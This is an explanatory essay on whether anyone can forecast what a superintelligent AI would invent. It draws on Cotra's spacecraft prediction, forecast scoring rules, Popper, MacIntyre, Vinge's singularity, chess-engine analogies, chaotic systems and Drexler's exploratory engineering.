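# Can anyone predict what a superintelligence would invent, and how would such predictions be checked?

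## What does it mean to predict a superintelligence's inventions?

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, including research and invention. Nobody has built one, but researchers and futurists have for decades made often quite specific predictions about what it would invent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed technologies that it could develop quickly, including molecular manufacturing (building objects with molecular precision), uploading (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) and self-replicating space probes.

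People who predict a superintelligence's inventions are describing the work of an inventor far more capable than they are. Whether they can do better than guess depends partly on what they are predicting, and one sentence about a future technology often contains several predictions.

### What counts as a superintelligence

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity. This excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but perform worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition to prohibit the technology, similarly describes it as AI that can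 significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

Other people define superintelligence differently. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the MIT professor Max Tegmark gives the example of a cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all eight billion people. Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, set a lower bar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would outlaw systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. President Trump used the word much more loosely in September 2026, when he said that all United States documents would call AI "super intelligence", as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. A forecast about what will exist two years after superintelligence arrives therefore refers to a different date under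 each definition.

### Why planners care now

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The paper compares this to the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The first atomic bomb test would then come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Governments would have little time to study a technology after it appeared, so they would have to do some of their preparation beforehand. What they should prepare depends on which technologies are coming. For example, the paper discusses rules for claiming resources in space, which are urgent only if AI would soon make those resources reachable.

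Some organisations have started planning for what advanced AI could bring. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025) of RAND, a research organisation, told a US Senate subcommittee what could follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that equals or outperforms people across most tasks. He listed "wonder weapons" first and said that RAND was planning for such problems. RAND also runs exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), in which participants rehearse the US response to a national crisis that occurs as AI transforms the world.

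Some plans depend directly on a predicted invention. In a recent paper, which Daily Thanthi's *மனித ஆயுள் 1,400 ஆண்டுகள் வரை அதிகரிக்கக்கூடும்* summarised in Tamil, Bostrom weighs the danger of building superintelligence before it is safe against the harm of waiting. He considers that harm large mostly because he expects superintelligence to find treatments that stop ageing, and without them much of the argument for haste disappears. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year. If everyone kept that rate for life, the average lifespan would be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,429 years.

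### One prediction taken apart

Ajeya Cotra, who works on risk assessment at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent far faster than people could. A year or two into that process, they would likely develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, quotes the prediction in full.

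Epoch AI paraphrases the prediction's condition as the automation of AI research. But the automation of AI research and the arrival of a vast population of superhuman agents could be months or years apart, and "a year or two" could be counted from either. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Cotra gave the early 2030s as a rough date for a related milestone, AI that beats every human expert at work done on a computer. She thinks such systems could control enough robots to produce their own chips within perhaps one or two years after that, though she is very unsure how hard this will be.

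The prediction also includes a function, meaning what the technology would do. In this case, a spacecraft would travel at close to the speed of light. A design forecast also covers how the technology would work. Cotra's sentence doesn't include a design, such as details of the engines, fuel or shielding. "Molecular nanotechnology" is a little closer to a design because it specifies the scale at which the machines operate, but it doesn't describe the machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has forecast a function and a design together. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, he expects people to multiply their intelligence a million times by 2045 (a function) with the help of tiny robots that enter the brain through its capillaries (a design). If people reached that level of intelligence some other way, the design forecast would be wrong. Adding a design to a forecast can only lower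 its probability, because the design must also be correct.

Finally there is the date, a year or two after the start.

### Five claims in one sentence

People who repeat a prediction like Cotra's often slide between five different claims. The table sets them out for the spacecraft.

| Claim | What it means for the spacecraft | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The thing is physically possible | No law of nature forbids it | Physics and engineering calculations |
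| A superintelligence could invent it | The AI could arrive at a design that works | The abilities of AI, the difficulty of the technology, the experiments it requires |
| The superintelligence would choose to | The AI, or whoever directs it, would put effort into spacecraft | The goals of the AI and its controllers, and the law |
| It would do so by a date | The design exists within two years | The number and speed of AI workers, the length of experiments |
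| Someone would build and use the thing | Craft leave the solar system | Factories, energy, money, permits |

Physical possibility is the only one of the five claims that has nothing to do with AI. Relativity allows a spacecraft any speed below that of light, so Cotra's example passes this first test. A forecast of faster-than-light travel would fail it unless known physics is wrong, however intelligent the inventor is. Showing that an invention is possible doesn't show when it will arrive. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the premise that nanotechnology and self-replicating probes are possible in theory. It argues that another 500 years of progress would surely produce them, so AI with a hundredfold speed-up could do it in about five. The arithmetic is right, but the argument still needs support for its assumptions that 500 years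 would be enough and that every part of the research would go a hundred times faster.

Bostrom points out that a superintelligence would, by definition, be much better at inventing than people are, but this does not show that it could invent any particular device. The difficulty also depends on the device. Epoch AI notes that a nuclear weapon is probably much harder to develop than an axe, regardless of who develops it.

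People tend to list inventions they would like or fear, so they easily forget that an invention also depends on someone choosing to pursue it. Bostrom wrote in the 1990s that feasibility studies show, at best, what will happen if people want it to happen. A superintelligence may make these choices itself. If people stay in control, they may prefer cures for disease to starships, or forbid some lines of research altogether.

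Bostrom added that even where there is demand for a technology, we can't tell from its feasibility when it will arrive. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect AI to bring technologies close to their physical limits range from those who think a superintelligence would get there almost immediately to those who think the world would have to pass through intermediate stages. The timing would also differ by field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the largest speed-ups in subjects that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

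A finished invention can still go unused. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expects the country's drug regulator to stall new medicines for years and conservation groups to block new clean energy projects. Cotra made the same distinction between ability and use in January 2026, when she proposed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence the milestone of a "self-sufficient" population of AIs, which could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. She noted that AI might have the skills for this while people still ran the power plants. She doubts that such a gap would last more than a couple of years in the AI industry, because companies there are already automating as fast as they can. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra considers the milestone nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen. Much of their discussion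 concerns robots, profit incentives and the unwritten know-how of skilled workers.

### Turning the claim into a number

Cotra's "likely" could mean 55% or 95%. A probability forecast replaces the word with a number. Hers would be a conditional forecast, which is a probability for an event given that some other event happens first, here the arrival of superintelligence. To get from there to an expectation about the calendar, a forecaster multiplies:

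P(condition and invention) = P(condition) × P(invention, given the condition)

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15% before. Such automation is close to Cotra's condition. If "likely" means 70%, the chance that automation arrives by the end of 2028 and the inventions follow on Cotra's schedule is about 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. Someone can therefore agree with Cotra and still think this sequence is unlikely to begin so soon. If the condition is never met, perhaps because governments ban superintelligence, the conditional forecast can't be scored.

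The probabilities of the five claims multiply in the same way. A forecaster who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵).

A numerical forecast is of little use unless people can agree on whether the event happened. Deciding this by criteria fixed in advance is called resolution. Cotra's sentence has no such criteria, and was probably never meant to. It doesn't specify what fraction of light speed counts as "near", whether "develop" means a design, a prototype or a working craft, or whether one of the two technologies would be enough, or some third one just as startling. Cotra has complained that phrases like "cognitive tasks" let people agree on words while they imagine very different things, and she proposed self-sufficient AI partly to fix this. She thinks such AI might exist within five years and more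 likely than not will within ten. This forecast is much more precise but still hard to resolve, because nobody can remove all the humans to test it, and Cotra expects a period in which the answer is unclear. Questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus tend to rely on things that a judge can observe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites one on the arrival of general AI, which requires, among other things, that a system pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person.

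After resolution comes the score. Let p be the stated probability for a question, let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let N be the number of questions. The two standard scores are:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = −(1/N) × Σ [o × ln p + (1 − o) × ln(1 − p)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If a forecaster gives 70% to an event that then happens, the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the logarithmic score is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36. If the event does not happen, the scores are 0.49 and about 1.20. The two differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 99% to something that fails to happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a logarithmic score of about 4.6. For a mistaken 100%, the logarithmic score is infinite.

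Under both scoring rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p equals q, so stating a higher or lower probability makes the expected score worse. The expected logarithmic score has its minimum at the same point.

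Forecasters also want good calibration, which means that events they give a 70% chance, for example, happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many resolved questions, and calibration alone does not make a forecaster informative. If half the questions in a set resolve "yes", a person who answers 50% to every one is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, but their answers don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

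### Who makes these predictions

People who make such predictions tend to focus on different claims. AI researchers mostly address the condition and the date. *AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2025) is a dated scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, and *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about automating AI research. Cotra, who also belongs to this group, came third among more than 400 participants in a 2025 survey of AI forecasts, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*.

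Forecasting panels and platforms collect probabilities from many people on questions with written criteria. Some panels recruit superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments.

Engineering analysts start from the technology. Armstrong and Sandberg, whose work Epoch AI describes, took an existing design for a self-replicating probe and worked through the physics of sending such probes across the reachable universe. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size in weeks. Epoch AI wants more studies like Binder's, with explicit assumptions about the AI.

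Futurists make the widest range of predictions and seldom attach probabilities to them. Volný's *Renomovaný fyzik předpověděl, kam se dostane za 10 let svět* describes a July 2026 talk by the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross, who said it would soon be possible to design self-replicating probes that travel near the speed of light. This prediction is about design, so it could come true without anyone launching a probe.

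## Is it impossible in principle to predict what a smarter inventor will invent?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can know today what science will first discover tomorrow. His argument applies to every inventor, human or not. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought that people can't foresee what will happen once intelligences greater than their own exist, so his argument applies only when the inventor is more capable than the forecaster. If either of them is right without qualification, predictions like Cotra's are only guesses.

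### Popper's argument

Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* against what he called historicism, the view that the social sciences can find laws of history and use them to predict its course. Marxism is the best-known example. In his 1957 preface, which also opens the Spanish edition, *La miseria del historicismo* (Popper, 1972), he wrote that the book had shown historicism to be a fruitless method without actually refuting it. He then gave a refutation in five steps:

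1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism has an aim that it can't achieve.

Inventions are relevant to the first step. The economist Thomas Malthus, for example, predicted that a growing population would soon run out of food. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, points out that Malthus relied on the science of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about producing food.

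The argument depends mainly on its second step. Popper's informal reason for that step was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A blog post about the preface, Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, gives the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not a future discovery.

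Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof, but said he had given one elsewhere. That proof aims to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A predictor that tries will get its answer only after the event. Because the proof is purely logical, Popper applied it to predictors of any complexity, including whole societies of them. A superintelligence therefore couldn't work out today what it would discover next year.

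However, the proof is about predicting oneself. One predictor can sometimes forecast another. For example, a fast computer can run the same program as a slow one and print the answer first. People can't forecast a superintelligence this way because they are less capable than it is, but this obstacle comes from the difference in ability, which is Vinge's subject, and not from Popper's logic. Popper could reply that the forecasters and the superintelligence belong to one society, which can't predict its own future knowledge. Even so, as Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* points out, people may be able to foresee some important developments even if they can't foresee all of them.

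The same article has a more basic objection, which is that the second step is true only by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean what people will know later but don't know now. So nobody has any of it today, but that doesn't show that there is a lot of it, or that people can't predict what later scientists will believe. Anything they predict successfully stops counting as future knowledge. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

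The objection refutes the claim that logic alone settles the matter. Its author still thinks it likely that things nobody knows now will influence history, as they always have. How much of the future is unforeseeable is therefore an empirical question, and the answer could differ between spacecraft and medicines.

McDonough offers another explanation of why Popper believed the second step. Popper thought the world is less like a clock, which runs predictably, than a cloud, which constantly changes shape. On this reading, the difficulty is a matter of degree. McDonough thinks an economist can say something about the effect of a particular tax cut over the next 12 months, but not over the next 50 years.

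Popper also accepted that economists can test a theory by predicting that certain things will happen under certain conditions. He said that he had refuted only predictions of events that new knowledge could influence. This exemption doesn't cover forecasts of inventions, because an invention is new knowledge. But a forecaster can predict that someone will make a discovery without knowing the discovery itself. For example, a doctor can give a 70% chance to a malaria vaccine that works for life without knowing what will be in it.

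### The wheel and the flying machine

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre sharpened Popper's argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credits to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the person describing it has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that predicting an invention of this kind is "itself conceptually incoherent" (quoted by Ballor in *Tempering predictions of progress*).

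MacIntyre limited this claim to inventions that need a radically new concept. He did not count the flying machine as one, because anyone who knows what birds and machines are can combine the two concepts. He also distinguished prediction on rational grounds from mere foretelling. Mother Shipton, a legendary English prophetess of the sixteenth century, supposedly foresaw aeroplanes, but she had no reasons that anyone could examine.

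The wheel example works because the forecaster has to describe the wheel's parts, so it is an argument against design forecasts. It has much less force against function forecasts, which leave out how the technology works. Without describing a wheel, the Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that within ten years someone would find a way for one person to move a load that then took four. A sledge or a tame ox could also have made that prediction true.

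People have sometimes predicted what an invention would do without predicting its design. In Jules Verne's novel *Robur the Conqueror* (1886), dozens of propellers on tall masts keep a heavier-than-air craft aloft, but the aeroplanes of the following decades had fixed wings. According to Mises Wire, some people at the start of the twentieth century expected television although they didn't know how to build it.

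A forecast of what an invention will do still needs grounds, or it is no better than Mother Shipton's prophecies. People who expected flight could point to birds, which prove that something heavier than air can fly. A forecaster can also use engineering calculations to show that a device is feasible before anyone can build it.

Function forecasts are also limited because people can only predict functions that they can describe. Nobody in 1700 could have forecast a machine for editing genes, because nobody had the concept of a gene, but someone could have forecast that doctors would cure diseases that run in families. Forecasts about effects in ordinary life, such as healing, travelling or seeing far away, depend less on concepts that don't exist yet. Still, any list of a superintelligence's inventions that people write today will probably leave out some of the most important ones, even if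 the items on it are correct.

Some design forecasts are possible too. A superintelligence might build something that people have already designed but can't yet make, or combine parts that they already understand. Responding to a speech in which Bill Gates predicted that major advances would come from speech recognition, tablets that read handwriting and touch screens, Ballor noted that these mostly combined existing concepts, so MacIntyre's argument did not apply to them. Ballor also thought that radical innovations are, statistically, quite likely to happen even though nobody can say what they will be. That forecast would not help a government decide what to prepare for.

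MacIntyre had a separate argument about mathematics. He claimed that it is logically impossible for a program to examine the present state of mathematics and the talents of living mathematicians, then pick out some unproved statements that will be proved within ten years. He relied on the logician Alonzo Church's theorem that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement in a system rich enough to express arithmetic, whether the statement is provable.

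This argument proves less than MacIntyre thought. Church's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every statement. MacIntyre's program only has to pick out some statements, and it could do this by recognising problems on which mathematicians are making rapid progress. It could also give probabilities and sometimes be wrong, like any other forecaster. Church's theorem doesn't determine how often it would be right.

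### Inventions that several people make at once

MacIntyre's distinction raises the factual question of how many inventions need a radically new concept and how many follow from what people already know. Sociologists have looked for evidence in discoveries that several people made independently.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, four astronomers discovered sunspots in the early 1600s, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention depends on mental ability and on the earlier inventions available in a culture. Capable people are always being born, so once a society has boats and steam engines, someone will probably build a steamboat.

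In the early 1960s, the sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 multiple discoveries, most of which had two discoverers. He suspected that many discoveries with only one discoverer would have had more if other scientists hadn't abandoned the work when they learned that someone had finished it.

If Ogburn, Thomas and Merton are right, the next inventions depend more on existing knowledge than on the particular inventor. A forecaster could then learn something about those inventions by studying that knowledge, without having to think like the inventor.

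But multiple discoveries would also occur if researchers were choosing problems more or less at random. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a tree with 1,000 ripe apples and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one. The number of hands on each apple roughly follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one, which means that the share of apples with k hands on them is:

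P(k) = e⁻¹ / k!

The table compares this with Merton's cases.

| People who find the same thing | Apples out of 1,000 | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Not included |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

The model closely matches Merton's counts for two, three and four discoverers, but he found more large groups than it predicts, perhaps because some discoveries are riper than others. The top row matters most for forecasting because it shows that more than a third of the apples in Price's model are never picked, even though they are within reach. If invention works like this, a forecaster who correctly identifies what is ripe still can't be sure that anyone will invent it soon. A superintelligence might change this by trying far more of the available ideas than human researchers have time for.

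Multiple discoveries also don't show whether anyone could have predicted them. Natural selection was within the reach of two well-informed naturalists, Darwin and Wallace, in the 1850s, but that doesn't show that an observer in 1840 could have predicted the theory. MacIntyre would say that such an observer would have had to invent it. Lists of multiple discoveries also depend on what counts as the same discovery. Newton and Leibniz used different notation and different basic ideas, so they agreed more closely on what calculus does than on how it works.

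These inventors were all human, with similar abilities and often similar training, so it isn't surprising that they took similar next steps. A much more capable inventor might start from the same knowledge and see several steps further, or go in another direction. The evidence therefore supports forecasts of what a superintelligence would invent first, among things people were already close to inventing, better than forecasts of what it would invent later.

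### Vinge's claim

Vinge came to his view through writing fiction. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee made smarter by a computer. He later tried to write something like a sequel, about the first human with amplified intelligence, but the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. Vinge described this in *True Names and Other Dangers*, in a passage reproduced in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*. He wrote that he had extrapolated straightforwardly from existing technology and found himself falling over an abyss. He concluded that when greater intelligences appear, history will reach a singularity, a point at which extrapolation stops working and the world "will pass beyond our understanding".

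Campbell's objection was about writing a superhuman character. A novelist who wants to show such a mind at work has to write down its thoughts, and so must think of them first, as in the problem of the wheel. But Vinge drew a much broader conclusion, about the whole world in which such minds exist. A forecaster has an easier task than a novelist, because a forecast can leave out the thoughts and predict only some of their results.

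Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who wrote much of Arbital, an online reference work on the subject, based his answer to Vinge on this difference. He accepts that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, but rejects the claim that people can know nothing about it. He calls the resulting state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes more intelligent, an observer becomes less able to predict its actions but more confident of the result they will achieve.

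### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess is the standard example. "Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?", a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a person playing against Stockfish 17, an engine much stronger than any human.

Suppose a chess novice could predict every move Stockfish would make in any position. The novice could then play as well as Stockfish by making those moves. Since novices aren't as good as Stockfish, they can't predict all its moves. The same is true of the people who build chess programs. To make Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, play better than they could, its programmers had to give up the ability to predict its every move.

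The novice can still predict the winner. Suppose Stockfish has 20 legal moves and the novice, who has no idea which is best, gives each a 5% chance. These probabilities are well calibrated but almost useless, and their logarithmic score is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, whichever move Stockfish makes. If the novice also gives Stockfish a 99% chance of winning and it wins, that forecast scores −ln 0.99, or about 0.01.

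Players' ratings can supply such a probability. In the Elo system, which chess organisations use, a player whose opponent has a rating D points higher has an expected score, with a draw counting as half a point, of:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

For a gap of 800 points, the formula gives 1/101, or about 1%. The novice can use it without understanding any of Stockfish's moves. But it relies on a record of past games. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper sceptical about how capable superintelligence would be, notes that win rates are a poor guide when players are very unequal. If one player always wins, the results are the same whether that player is twice as good or a million times as good.

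Someone can be sure of the result of a game and unsure of every move, even though the moves determine the result. Arbital explains this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On each turn, the novice writes down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The novice is equally uncertain about each player's next move, yet should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue.

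Unlike RandomBlue's moves, Deep Blue's reflect information about the position that the novice lacks. The rules of chess fix the consequences of every move, but no human can work them all out. If Deep Blue makes a move that the novice gave only a 1% chance, it has rated that move above all the others, including the ones the novice thought were strong. The novice should conclude that the move is probably better than it looks and that the game is going worse than expected. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the novice should conclude that it has blundered.

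The same reasoning applies to research. If a superintelligence trying to cure a disease starts to study something that no doctor thinks is relevant, observers should suspect that the subject is relevant after all. This holds only if they have good reason to believe that the AI is competent and really is trying to cure the disease.

### What the chess analogy leaves out

The novice can confidently expect a chess engine to win because everyone knows what the engine is built to do and what the rules are. If the programmers had built it to lose as fast as possible, the novice would be wrong, and the engine's skill would make the mistake worse. Skill also doesn't help if the position doesn't allow a win. For example, the game is a draw when only the two kings are left on the board.

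For an invention, the probability therefore has three parts:

P(invention) = P(aim) × P(feasible, given the aim) × P(success, given both)

In this formula, "aim" means that the superintelligence tries to produce the invention, and "feasible" means that nature permits it with the time and materials available. Greater intelligence mainly raises the last term, the probability of success. If a forecaster assigns 60% to the aim, 50% to feasibility and 95% to success, the result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.95, or 28.5%. An AI capable enough to make success certain would raise the result only to 30%, so almost all the forecaster's remaining doubt is about the aim and feasibility.

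#### The aim

If Anyone Builds It acknowledges the first of these doubts in its wording. It says smarter AIs will more predictably reach "whatever destination they were steering toward", which doesn't tell a forecaster what that destination is. If people control the superintelligence, the destination depends on what they ask for, and they may not have decided yet. MacIntyre thought undecided choices were themselves a source of unpredictability. People can't predict their own decisions before they make them, so they can't predict how those decisions will affect what others do.

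MacIntyre found another source of unpredictability in competition. People in a conflict try to mislead each other, which often requires misleading outside observers too. He concluded that losers are easier to predict than winners, because winners are better at deception. A company or government that uses a superintelligence to develop weapons would have the same reason to hide its work.

Some aims are easier to guess. In an example on Arbital, people find a huge alien machine whose purpose they don't know. They might still recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity. Many different goals require energy, so an observer who doesn't know an intelligent agent's final goal can still expect it to want energy. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. It gives some support to forecasts about better ways to collect energy or build computers, which would be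 useful for almost any purpose, but much less to a forecast that a superintelligence would cure baldness.

#### What nature allows

In chess, the rules settle which results are possible. Inventors have to discover the rules as they go along, and some goals may turn out to be out of reach for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* gives an example with a simple equation:

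xₜ = xₜ₋₁² − 1.9

Here x could be the position of an object in metres, with a new value every second. If x starts at 0.5, the next value is 0.25 − 1.9, or −1.65. The object moves back and forth without ever repeating its pattern. If someone measures the starting position with an error of one ten-billionth of a metre, their predictions are accurate for about 44 seconds, after which they bear little relation to the object's actual position. Systems that magnify small errors in this way are called chaotic.

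The paper then tests how much a better measurement would help. It defines the forecast horizon as the time until the prediction is off by more than 50%. The horizon was 49 seconds with the original error and 74 seconds with a measurement a million times more accurate, so each tenfold improvement adds only about four seconds. Even if measurements were accurate to the Planck length, which the paper treats as the smallest measurable distance, the horizon would be only about three times the original. The paper also cites weather researchers who think that local forecasts can't reach beyond 15 or 16 days, however good the data.

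If the weather researchers are right, a superintelligence could not predict the weather in London on a particular afternoon a year ahead. A forecaster who reasons from chess might expect otherwise, because a superintelligence would be so much better than people at everything. The same caution applies to any invention that depends on predicting a chaotic system in detail.

The paper then concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at planning, which does not follow. Inventors can often choose designs that don't require detailed predictions. An engineer can't predict every gust of wind that will hit a bridge, but can build it to withstand any wind below a certain speed. Even the chaotic equation allows a reliable prediction of this kind, since x always stays between −2 and 2. The paper's own work on chess also suggests that small advantages add up. Stockfish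 chose moves in 100 positions while searching different numbers of possible continuations. After a certain point, doubling that number changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time. Yet the paper estimates that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60% to 70% of games.

### Options the forecaster has not thought of

Chess also has a fixed list of legal moves, so the best move is always on the list even if a novice can't identify it. An inventor can do things that nobody has thought to list. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses the term "cognitive uncontainability" for situations in which people can't imagine or search all of an AI's options.

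In a stronger version, people don't know all the rules, and might not recognise the AI's solution if someone showed it to them. Arbital's example is an eleventh-century reader looking at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. The machine compresses a fluid, lets it release heat outdoors, and then lets it expand and evaporate indoors, which absorbs heat from the room. The reader would see pipes and a pump, but without knowing how pressure, evaporation and temperature are related, they would have no reason to think the device could cool anything.

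This is more likely in what Arbital calls rich domains, where more thinking keeps producing better solutions. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because people can work out the best move in every position, so a superintelligence couldn't surprise them or do better. But Arbital notes that even tic-tac-toe becomes rich when the opponent is a real person, whom a player could bribe or distract. Some hard problems aren't rich either. If the only good solution is hidden among countless equally bad ones, with no clues about where to search, a superintelligence might do no better than people.

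Unknown options are most damaging to forecasts that a superintelligence will be unable to do something. A person in the tenth century who tried to set an upper limit on twentieth-century technology would have set it far too low, because they could only rule out the methods they knew. A forecaster who says that AI can't cure a disease because every known approach fails is in a similar position. A limit based on a law of nature is more secure because it also applies to methods nobody has thought of, but the forecaster still has to be right about the law.

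Forecasts that a superintelligence will be able to do something are safer. If a workable method already exists on paper, it will still work after others are discovered. But the new methods may well be better, and then the superintelligence would have no reason to use the one the forecaster had in mind. For example, Cotra's near-light-speed spacecraft could go unbuilt if an AI found a cheaper way to learn about distant stars. A broader forecast, that AI will soon greatly extend what people can learn about other solar systems, would still hold if the method changed.

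### Recognising an idea after seeing it

The reader of the blueprint is an extreme case, because nine centuries of science separate the reader from the machine. A study of chess grandmasters provides some evidence about smaller gaps. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues asked whether top players could learn ideas from AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind trained to superhuman strength by having it play against itself, without human games to imitate.

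AlphaZero outputs moves without explanations, so Schut and colleagues had to extract its concepts from the long list of numbers with which it represents each position. They looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero rated highest from worse ones in its search, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They kept only concepts that were teachable, which they tested by training another program on example positions and checking whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves in new ones. They also filtered for novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with human games and keeping the concepts that fitted AlphaZero's play better.

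Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

The grandmasters had studied chess all their lives without mastering these ideas, yet they made progress after seeing a limited number of examples. This suggests that people can sometimes recognise and use a superhuman idea they would not have come up with. The result is much weaker evidence about the ideas of a superintelligence. Four players are a small sample, and practice on difficult positions may have helped them regardless of the concept. The researchers had also removed the concepts they couldn't teach to another program, so the experiment didn't test the ideas that people would probably find hardest.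 And the grandmasters already knew the rules of chess, whereas the eleventh-century reader doesn't know the physics behind the air conditioner.

Even that reader could check a forecast of an invention's function. If someone had predicted a machine that cools a room in summer, the reader could confirm the prediction just by standing next to a working one.

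## Can physics and engineering show today what could be built later?

Engineers can sometimes show that a device would work long before anyone can build it. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who began studying molecular manufacturing in the 1970s, calls this exploratory engineering. It is mainly used to show that a device is physically possible, which is the first of the five claims in a prediction like Cotra's.

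### How exploratory engineering works

An exploratory engineer chooses a function, such as reaching orbit, and designs something that would perform it, whether or not today's factories could build the design. The work resembles the early stage of ordinary engineering, when a team settles the general design before drawing every part. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains that exploratory design leads to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could make, rather than to a product.

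The engineer uses only well-tested physics. In *Theoretical Applied Science*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo considers this a completely different task from predicting a new theory or predicting that experiments will confirm an unproven one.

Wide safety margins protect a design against errors. In a passage from his book *Radical Abundance* (2013), which the blog Farnam Street reproduces, Drexler imagines predictions that might be 10% off for reasons nobody understands. A scientist would want to find the reasons, but an engineer can add a 50% margin of safety and move on. For example, if a strut has to carry 100 tonnes, the engineer designs it to carry 150. If the calculations overstated its strength by 10%, it can still carry about 136. Exploratory engineers can use wider margins than ordinary engineers because their designs don't have to compete on price or performance.

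Finally, an engineer's claim is more modest than a general physical theory. In another passage from the book, quoted in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*, Drexler notes that an engineer proposing a design claims only that "there exists a potential physical system" of a certain kind, which one working example can prove. A general theory covers all possible physical systems, so a single counterexample can disprove it.

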